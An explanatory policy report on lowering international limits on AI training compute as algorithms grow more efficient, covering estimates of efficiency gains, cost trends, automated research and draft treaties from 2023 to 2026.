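# Lowering international limits on AI training compute as algorithms become more efficient

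## How a compute threshold works and why a fixed one weakens

A compute threshold is an amount of total training computation above which a rule, a ban or a threat applies to an AI model's development. The European Union imposes legal duties above such a threshold, as the United States did for a time, and several groups of researchers have proposed that states go further and agree internationally to prohibit training above a set threshold. In all of these schemes, a fixed threshold weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A limit that keeps dangerous models out of reach this year may no longer do so in a few years. One answer is a declining schedule, which is a plan to lower the threshold over time, either fixed in advance or reviewed regularly.

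### What the threshold counts

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During a training run, a computer processes data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's performance. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations the computer carries out, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

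Developers train large models on specialised processors called AI chips. Chips differ in speed, so proposals often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. By that measure, 10,000 H100s at full speed would need about 117 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips fall short of full speed. The largest data centre in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in under 19 hours.

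### Why computation stands in for capability

Governments care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. They can use training compute as a substitute because it can be estimated in advance. The case for it starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows, and from the looser observation that models with lower error tend to be more capable. Developers plan expensive runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute beforehand from the model's design and the quantity of data. Afterwards, the owner of the data centre can check the figure without seeing the design or the data. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. With given methods, a developer cannot cut the compute and keep the same model, whereas it can tune a model to do badly on a particular test without losing its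 abilities.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment visible to satellites, but that detection gets much harder below that size.

Compute is still not a good measure of risk. It correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with harm, but each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't account for how widely people adopt a model and partly because efficiency gains may force very frequent updates to the threshold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided between those who favour well-made compute thresholds,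 those who would avoid them, and those who would accept them in combination with more direct measures of risk.

### Reporting, prohibition and threat

How much a compute threshold's crudeness matters depends on what happens when a training run crosses it. In the mildest use, the developer only has to report information. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, for example, required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. If that threshold is too low, developers do unnecessary paperwork and officials waste some time. Heim and Koessler defend using compute this way, as a first filter followed by a closer examination to determine what the developer must do next. As a rule of thumb, they say, cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties.

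A prohibition goes against that rule. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They argue that the limit should err low because nobody knows where danger begins, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also supports letting a crude measure trigger a halt, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot cover failures that nobody has foreseen. It proposes using such tests to recalibrate the threshold over time.

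A compute threshold can also serve as a deterrence trigger, which needs no treaty. A state can announce that it will act against a rival's AI project, perhaps by sabotage, if the rival uses more than a certain amount of compute to train a model. Each side has to estimate the other's compute through its own intelligence services, and an error could lead a state to attack a harmless project or fail to act against a dangerous one.

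### Deriving the schedule

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Better algorithms and data make both conditions harder to meet.

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes C0 FLOP to reach today, and that better methods divide this requirement by a factor g every year. After t years the same capability takes C0/g^t. A threshold that starts at T0 therefore keeps its original distance from the danger only if it moves at the same rate:

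T(t) = T0 / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), which is at the low end of the published estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP must fall to 3.3 x 10^25 after one year and to about 1.1 x 10^25 after two to keep limiting models to the same capability. This is a tenfold reduction roughly every 25 months. If the threshold stays at 10^26, a legal training run at the limit after two years can produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 9 x 10^26 FLOP at the start.

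The formula also shows how long a fixed limit stays safe. If negotiators set T0 below C0 by a factor of m as a safety margin, the margin runs out after log(m)/log(g) years. At g = 3, a tenfold margin lasts the same 25 months. A hundredfold margin, which would forbid much training that is harmless today, lasts a little over four years.

### The cost in money falls faster

The schedule limits the number of operations used in training, but each operation gets cheaper as chips improve, so breaking the limit also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold, has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66. This gain multiplies with the gain from more efficient algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 x 1.49, or about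 4.5, each year.

The table tracks one capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in year zero. The starting cost of $70 million is Heim and Koessler's estimate, which covers only chip time for the final training run and assumes a cheap rental rate. The chip column assumes a 117-day run at full speed.

| Year | FLOP needed (g = 3) | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | $70 million |
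| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 3,300 | $16 million |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 1,100 | $3.5 million |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 370 | $780,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 x 10^24 | 120 | $175,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 x 10^23 | 41 | $39,000 |

These are extrapolations, but falls of this size have happened before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image classifier that cost over 1,000 dollars to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly 3.8 a year. Over shorter periods, the price of chip time can rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices rose 40 per cent during the 2026 surge in demand, though The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later described a sudden excess of supply.

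Cheaper chips are not a reason to lower the threshold. As Heim and Koessler point out, they let more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't change what such a model can do. For a reporting rule, cheaper chips can even be a reason to raise the threshold, because otherwise startups and academics become subject to duties meant for the richest companies. Raising it reduces that burden, but the regulator accepts more risk in exchange. For a ban, cheaper chips mean more potential violators.

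### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance over time, because it requires less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, which benefits everyone, including those who spend most. In their example, a large investor at the frontier is the first to reach a new capability. By the time a mid-sized company can train a model with that capability, the large investor has moved on to something stronger. Groups with very little money, such as academics or hobbyists, reach the capability later still. Capabilities therefore spread without the leader losing its lead. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery and the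 wider spread, when governments can still prepare, the "critical period".

Under an enforced fixed cap, the performance effect continues, and the best legal model improves each year as if its compute had grown by the factor g. If the cap instead falls by the factor g each year, the best legal model stays about as capable as it was. Under either cap, the access effect continues, and a secret run would need fewer chips and less money each year, as in the table, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

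The schedule also restricts the leading developers more each year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If it would keep growing at that rate without a limit, then two years into a schedule with g = 3, developers' intended runs would be 25 times larger and the largest permitted runs nine times smaller. The ratio between them would have grown by a factor of 225.

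Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could use their stronger models to find and counter threats from weaker ones, for instance by detecting cyberattacks automatically. A cap that holds everyone to the same level also removes much of this defensive advantage, though how much that matters depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

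### What a declining schedule assumes

The formula is simple because it relies on four assumptions: danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level is known, g is known, and improvements spread from whoever finds them to everyone else.

The level of capability that is dangerous may change over time. It can rise if society gets better at withstanding what a given model makes possible, or if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Heim and Koessler conclude that the pace of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, and that in some circumstances the threshold could stay where it is or rise. That seems right if the other conditions hold steady or improve. But they also allow that malicious actors may become more numerous or more capable. A weaker model than before might then be too dangerous, and a schedule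 that tracks g would lower the threshold too slowly.

The starting threshold, T0, is even less certain. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a level of training compute to prohibit, and these levels run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At g = 3, a threshold would take more than six years to fall from the highest level to the lowest, so the choice of T0 can matter more than the first years of scheduled reductions. Some dangerous tools may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP, and think that similar tools could help develop bioweapons. Models can also become more capable after the initial run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and users can get more out of a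 finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training thresholds as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. At 60, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to 2.8 x 10^22 in two years. Smaller errors also matter because they compound. If a treaty assumes 3 and the truth is 6, its threshold is twice as high as it should be after one year and 32 times as high after five. The rate might also change, since algorithmic progress is largely ordinary research and engineering, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects AI to automate relatively early. Regular review keeps these errors smaller. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends it at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler,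 writing about the American order, recommend it at least every couple of months. If g is 3, a threshold left unchanged for a year becomes three times as high as it should be, while one left for two months becomes about 20 per cent too high.

In describing the access effect, Pilz and colleagues assume that every actor gets the same improvements at the same time. In practice, companies keep some of their best methods secret, so a developer with a private improvement can reach the dangerous level of capability while staying below a threshold that regulators calculated from public methods. Regulators could base the threshold on that developer's methods instead, but they would have to know what the developer had found, and they would restrict everyone else more than the risk from those others requires. Released models create a separate gap. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone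 with enough chips to run the model has its capabilities without doing a training run to which a threshold could apply.

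## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, run from about 1.6 to 60. They differ partly because of error and partly because researchers measure different things. Some count only improvements to the training method, while others also include better data, or everything a developer does after the main training run.

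MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, first author of the institute's draft treaty, distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the leading models if their compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is often faster, because followers know that the capability is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI in the newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

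How fast a compute threshold should fall depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one developer has trained such a model and others can copy or query it, the catch-up rate applies, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities. But Ho points out that distillation doesn't help a developer get past the best model anyone has trained so far. Catch-up rates are therefore too high an estimate of how fast a ban weakens if the ban has kept everyone short of the dangerous capability.

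### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

Researchers can measure catch-up directly by picking a capability level and listing the models that reach it in order of release. They keep only the models that needed less training compute than every earlier one on the list, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute over time. If the line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of g = 10^s each year.

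Scher estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell, using models released from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures came from Epoch AI, and the capability scores came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate trend line for every five points on the index. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year (1.21 orders of magnitude). A weighted average of the lines, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave a factor of nearly 60 a year (1.76 orders of magnitude).

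As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 40 or more a year.

The weakness of this method is that each line is based on only a few models. Scher's line for 45 points covers six models over seven months and falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, while the line for 50 points has two models and falls by a factor of 2. Without the 45-point line, the weighted average would be about 25 a year instead of nearly 60. In a more extreme example from Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

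It is implausible that methods improved that much in a month. A line that starts from an inefficient model partly reflects that model's inefficiency. When Scher left out two models with very large training runs, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so those two models alone do not explain the high rates. Missing data can also distort the lines, because many companies don't disclose their training compute, and an efficient model with no compute figure is left out of the comparison.

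Newer models also have advantages that the method counts as training efficiency. Their developers may have trained them with the benchmarks in mind, and many of them reason at length before answering, which uses compute that isn't included in the training total. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote such long answers that it cost more to run than the larger model it beat. Scher doesn't think running costs matter much for catastrophic risk, because running a model through one dangerous task usually costs little, and cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That seems right for an attack that only has to succeed once, but less so for a project that needs millions of hours of AI work.

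Scher forecast that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow. On Scher's central forecast, an equally capable model would need 1.9 x 10^23 FLOP a year later, which the treaty would permit with monitoring.

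### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models at once and assumes a relationship between capability, compute and time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Ho and other researchers, uses a simple version:

C = k log10(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To hold C constant while b rises, log10(F) has to fall by the rise in b divided by k. So if b rises by Δb a year,

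log10(g) = Δb / k

The estimate is very sensitive to k. If methods add one unit of capability a year, g is 10 when a tenfold increase in compute also adds one unit, but 3.2 when it adds two. To find k, researchers need a family of models that one developer trained with the same methods at several sizes, and few such families have public data. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis relied on 12 of Meta's Llama models. Its main estimate was a factor of 6 a year, with results from 2 to 50 depending on the family, and a different fitting method gave 20. As a check, the researchers also drew lines through efficient models, which gave a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400. They considered the lines less reliable than the statistical model, but Scher objected that the lines used more models.

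Policy proposals most often quote an older estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. It covered only pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, not the later stages that turn it into an assistant or teach it to reason. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 64. MIRI's draft treaty uses 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, based on research from 2024.

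Ho has since described a serious problem with that work. The statistical model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some are well ahead. If the developers with the best methods also buy the most compute, the model attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

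### Estimates from 2026

Ho reviewed these estimates in February 2026 and settled on a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. This figure includes training after pretraining. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and expected the figure to change with further thought. It is above 3 partly because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. Ho and Arden Berg had earlier estimated that this training improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. But that was a single jump, and there is too little public data to tell how fast such training improves from year to year. A simpler comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, implies a lower factor of 2 to 5 a year. The two models took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much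 better on a test of general knowledge.

The most recent estimate is lower still. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four measurements in October and estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.92 log points), with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, the most important of the four measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. It comes from work on prices by the group behind *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, after limiting the data to openly released models, where competition keeps profit margins small, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

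A small distilled model can be cheap to run even if its developer first had to train an expensive teacher. Running costs can therefore fall quickly while the compute needed to create a new capability falls slowly. Tadepalli's figure suggests that 60 is too high as a general rate of progress, but a treaty should not adopt it as its value of g.

### Improvements that save more at larger scale

If the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of 10 every year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of such gains. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in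 efficiency from 2012 to 2023.

The researchers took a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Each improvement reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 4, and most by far less. The savings also overlapped. Based on separate measurements, four later improvements should together have saved a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Even with published estimates for the changes they could not test, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at this small scale.

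Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, over a range of model sizes. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at about 3 x 10^16. An improvement whose savings grow with the size of the training run is called scale-dependent. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the usual way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, also saves more in very large runs.

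The total efficiency gain over an LSTM, projected to the size of the largest training runs in 2025, was 21,400-fold. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 91 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. With training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025. On those dates, efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year with growing runs (doubling every 7 months) and about 1.9-fold a year with constant ones (doubling every 13 months). Hans Gundlach instead dates the 155-fold gain to 2012 to 2023, which makes it 1.58-fold a year.

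Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains how this can mislead a statistical estimate. Suppose everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but kept making their training runs larger. Each year the newest model would beat an LSTM of the same size by a wider margin, and the usual method would record this as annual progress in algorithms. The estimate depends on which architecture the models are compared with. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

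The comparison with today's methods is the one that matters for a compute threshold. In Byrnes' imagined world, the compute needed for a fixed capability would stop falling after 2018, so the threshold wouldn't need to be lowered. This is a good reason to doubt that the historical factor of 3 would continue under a cap. It's a weaker objection to Scher's lines, which compare models with the same score in years when nearly all of them were already Transformers. Something other than the switch to Transformers must have reduced the compute, such as better data, distillation or reasoning.

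Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP after training models with only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and LSTMs with less than 10^17. That is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude, and the saving could grow at a different rate over that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They get the combined saving of 1.33 for the four later improvements from curves fitted across model sizes, but would get 2.7 from individual training runs. Their total for 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 6,930, or about 2.2 a year, against the 22,000 they set out to explain.

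### Progress at a fixed size, and the part played by data

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later tested the low estimate against the NanoGPT speedrun. In this competition, programmers train a model about as large as the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of error, as fast as they can, on eight H100 chips. The organisers publish every record with its code, so the improvements are unusually well documented. Gundlach found that the FLOP needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019, close to the 1.58 from the earlier experiments.

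The competition fixes the data and the model size. It leaves out better data, larger runs and all training after pretraining, so 1.6 is too low an estimate of the total gains a developer could make. For the gains the competition does measure, 1.6 might be a little too high, because some winning tricks work only on this task or at this size. When Gundlach added an estimate of the gains from better data and better use of it, the rate rose to about 2.2.

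Researchers still disagree about how much of the progress comes from better data. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated the effects of better model design and better training text between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model. GPT-2's developers used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while developers now filter text from the whole internet with models that predict which pages will be useful. Taken at face value, the result means that most pretraining progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, but Gundlach suspects that much of the gain came from using data properly, for example by training on fresh text instead of repeating the same pages many times.

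Byrnes is the most sceptical about algorithms. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks changes to the core learning method since 2018 have saved less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30 per cent a year. He tests this against nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He suggests the 600-fold saving could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from running the chips better and 8 from data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, and together they give a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

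The source of the gains matters to regulators as much as the rate. A cap on the size of training runs limits what developers can gain from scale-dependent improvements, but they can keep collecting and filtering data under almost any cap. Forethought cites one study in which filtering helped in small runs but became harmful in very large ones. If that holds generally, filtering is most useful to developers restricted to small runs by a cap.

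### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

Forethought infers from the work on scale that a cap would last longer than the historical rate suggests. Much of the past gain came from using a few methods in ever larger runs, and a cap stops that growth. Almost all of the 155-fold gain at constant scale came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which cannot happen again. A cap might also keep developers from finding the next such method, because without larger runs they could overlook it or drop it after a disappointing test. The Transformer, for example, looks like a moderate improvement in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and its full advantage appears only in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues also expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

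This weakens one argument for the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, because MIRI assumed that efficiency would keep tripling every year. (Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about plans that let training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress.) But the evidence comes from pretraining, and Forethought considers it likely but unproven that reasoning training also works better at larger scale. The comparison also keeps training runs at 10^18 FLOP, a million times below MIRI's ban level, and developers could test many ideas at sizes in between.

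Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how many past innovations a compute cap would have prevented. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total compute needed to develop each one and the speed of the hardware its inventors used. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

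These caps are very strict. GPT-2 took about 1.9 x 10^21 FLOP to train, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about its size, data and number of passes over the data. That is less than 1/500 of MIRI's ban level and below the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty's monitoring would begin. Half of the innovations would therefore have been possible in projects too small to be inspected.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gain, so half of the inventions could represent most of the saved compute or very little of it. The count also doesn't show whether the inventors would have recognised a good idea without large runs to confirm it. Ho cites OpenAI researcher Alex Paino, who says that many innovations look good in small tests and fail in large ones, so a developer under a cap would have more trouble telling which to keep. Barnett also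 finds that among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. If this continues, a fixed cap will prevent more such innovations over time.

Both findings can be right. A cap probably removes much of the efficiency gain that came from larger runs, while gains continue from better data, distillation from existing models, and inventions that take less compute to develop. A threshold would therefore still erode, though more slowly than in an unrestricted race.

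### How long a threshold would last

The formula for how long a safety margin lasts also gives the time until a capability needs only a hundredth of its original compute. Falling to a ten-thousandth takes twice as long. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows when the requirement would fall to 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for banning training in MIRI's draft, and to 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring it.

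| g | Basis | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | Ho, best guess for all training | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | Scher, forecast of catch-up | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the lowest rate, a ban on training above 10^24 would keep this capability out of reach for almost ten years without the limit being lowered. At the highest rate, a laboratory could legally train such a model in a little over a year, and could do so below the monitoring threshold a year after that. Under Ho's estimate alone, the 80 per cent interval for the required compute to fall to 10^24 is 1.2 to 6.6 years. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer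 graphics card, at which point governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

The lower rows apply best to a capability that a public model already has. If developers obey a cap, a rate between 2 and 10 seems more plausible for a capability that no one has reached. Treaty drafts tend to use a factor of 3, which is within that range but leaves out all progress after pretraining, so a cautious negotiator should treat it as near the minimum.

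### What automated research could do to the rate

The table assumes that g stays constant, but it may not, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8 per cent a year later.

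Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models when such help would make progress accelerate without additional chips or human researchers. AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research task, because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit progress. They must also do more work per unit of compute, because a fixed supply of chips has to cover ever more tasks. Progress speeds up if both the range of tasks and the work per unit of compute more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles, because each round of progress then makes a larger next round possible. If either less than doubles, progress slows down.

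AI efficiency is close to the dividing line between progress that accelerates and progress that does not. It has grown by 0.92 log points a year while the number of researchers has grown by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, so a doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times more efficient. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome by far the most. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

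A cap on training runs would not directly prevent developers from using the models they already have as AI researchers, but it might still slow progress. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and Ho expects both to be serious bottlenecks, especially if the best improvements show their value only in large runs. Ho nevertheless gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year after AI research is automated, which would reduce a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to 10^21.

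Other work suggests delays but no firm barrier. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers would be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Even a much smaller change would make a schedule that states had fixed in advance too lax. If the schedule assumed that the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and automation raised the true rate to 10-fold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. Negotiators could assume a faster rate from the start, but if the acceleration never came, they would ban much harmless training. They could also let a technical body revise the rate as new measurements arrive, though the body would need data on training compute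 and methods that companies now keep secret.

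## Draft treaties with a cap that can be lowered, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, proposals for an international cap have included some way of lowering it, but none of the main drafts sets a rate. The drafts that specify a number all ban training above 10^24 FLOP. They differ mainly in who may change that number, how many governments must agree, and whether states should also restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

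### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME magazine article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too short and that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite. He wanted governments to set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms became more efficient. The ceiling would apply to everyone, including governments and militaries. The passage doesn't specify a starting limit, how fast to lower it, or who would do so.

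Later that year, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that one international facility do all the world's advanced AI research and that every other training run above a set size be illegal. Member governments would require cloud companies, which rent out most of the computing power that AI developers use, to block larger runs. They suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with a lower threshold above which national regulators would supervise training. They saw that compute might become a poor guide to capability as advanced models got smaller and cheaper, so they said the consortium should "lower the threshold over time", but they did not estimate how quickly.

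The consortium's own research could also weaken the cap. One of its tasks might be to match existing AI systems while relying less on large models whose workings nobody understands. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such methods became public, other developers could use them to make the largest models much more capable, so they want the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states. The consortium would at least know early how far the threshold had to fall, because it would have made some of the discoveries itself.

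Miotti's *Taking control* presented the plan to governments before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, although the posted copy is dated 2025. Here too the consortium would choose the threshold and update it. Miotti recommended starting at 10^24 FLOP, which the paper describes as around the size of ChatGPT, because most AI development needs far less. One country could adopt a cap and then draft a treaty for others to sign. The paper also proposed wording for the summit, under which the limit "shall be revised over time to account for advances in the technology".

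*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the upper threshold. In Article III, they recognise that dangerous AI will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and new ways of prompting finished models. The parties would negotiate to create an agency to take over the adjustments. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build the prohibited systems safely.

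Article III contains neither a rate for lowering the threshold nor a voting rule. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the threshold would already be three times too high when the first conference opened, and a disagreement there could leave it unchanged.

Each reduction in the threshold would also outlaw some models that companies had trained legally and that people were already using, because the treaty bans possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as developing them. This would give governments a reason to delay reductions. A smaller problem is that the treaty's definitions count only 32-bit operations. Developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which a literal reading would leave out.

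Article II of Miotti's draft treaty bans human-level AI and superintelligence however much compute they take, but the treaty does not restrict research into efficiency. The ban covers a dangerous system trained below the threshold, but it only works if someone can recognise the system in time.

### The training limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues released their much longer draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026, and in July Scher and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. The draft would commit the United States, China and any states that join them to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

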